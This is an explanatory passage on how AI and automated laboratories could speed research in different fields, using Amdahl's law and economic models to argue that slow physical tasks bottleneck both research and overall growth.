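Whether faster experiments speed up research and growth depends on the field. This table applies Amdahl's law to three kinds of field, using guesses for the share of research time that AI and purpose-built machines could eliminate.

| Kind of field | Share eliminated | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few physical experiments, such as mathematics and software | 95% | 20 |
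| Experiments that suit machines, such as catalysts and dyes | 60% | 2.5 |
| Living things, clinical trials or large-scale building, such as drugs and power plants | 20% | 1.25 |

Thang Luong, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, already worries about "proof indigestion", in which AI produces proofs faster than people can review them. But faster progress in such fields does not necessarily make the economy grow much faster. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, and in Jones and Tonetti's model, making it infinitely productive would raise output by only about 1%.

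Research on AI could have a larger effect, because better AI would speed up other fields too. Erdil and Barnett point out that AI research also needs experiments, which run on computer chips. They do not know the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments, but an estimate for labour and equipment in American manufacturing is 0.7. With that elasticity, if researchers account for half of the cost and become infinitely productive, AI research would go about five times as fast until more chips were made.

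Self-driving laboratories help most directly in the middle group. A better catalyst can raise a chemical plant's output without extra workers if it fits the existing equipment. A new battery material may require a new factory, and then the gain depends on how fast people can build one.

Slow tasks hold back each field, and slow fields then hold back the economy, which Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck". If the economy needed the three kinds of field in the table equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, the combined speed-up would be 2.4-fold. Making mathematics and software research instant would raise it only to 2.5, while raising the share eliminated in the slowest kind of field from 20% to 60% would raise it to 3.5.

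General-purpose robots could provide some of that improvement by operating on mice, collecting samples and building test plants. But they could not make a mouse age faster or show in a week whether a drug prevents dementia. Better laboratory models and faster approval of trials, neither of which requires dexterous robots, would help more with those delays.

Production also needs manual work, but much of it suits purpose-built machines better than research does. A car factory makes the same weld millions of times, so the cost of setting up a welding robot is small per car. Construction, repairs and care are more like the many laboratory tasks that are each done rarely, because every building and patient is different.

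In Jones and Tonetti's model, infinitely productive machines for 95% of tasks would make output about 3.6 times as large if people always had to do the other 5%, such as rewiring an old building or looking after a confused patient at night. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at those remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. New ideas could raise that rate by giving electricians and nurses better tools, but in this model only machines that can do the remaining tasks would remove the limit.
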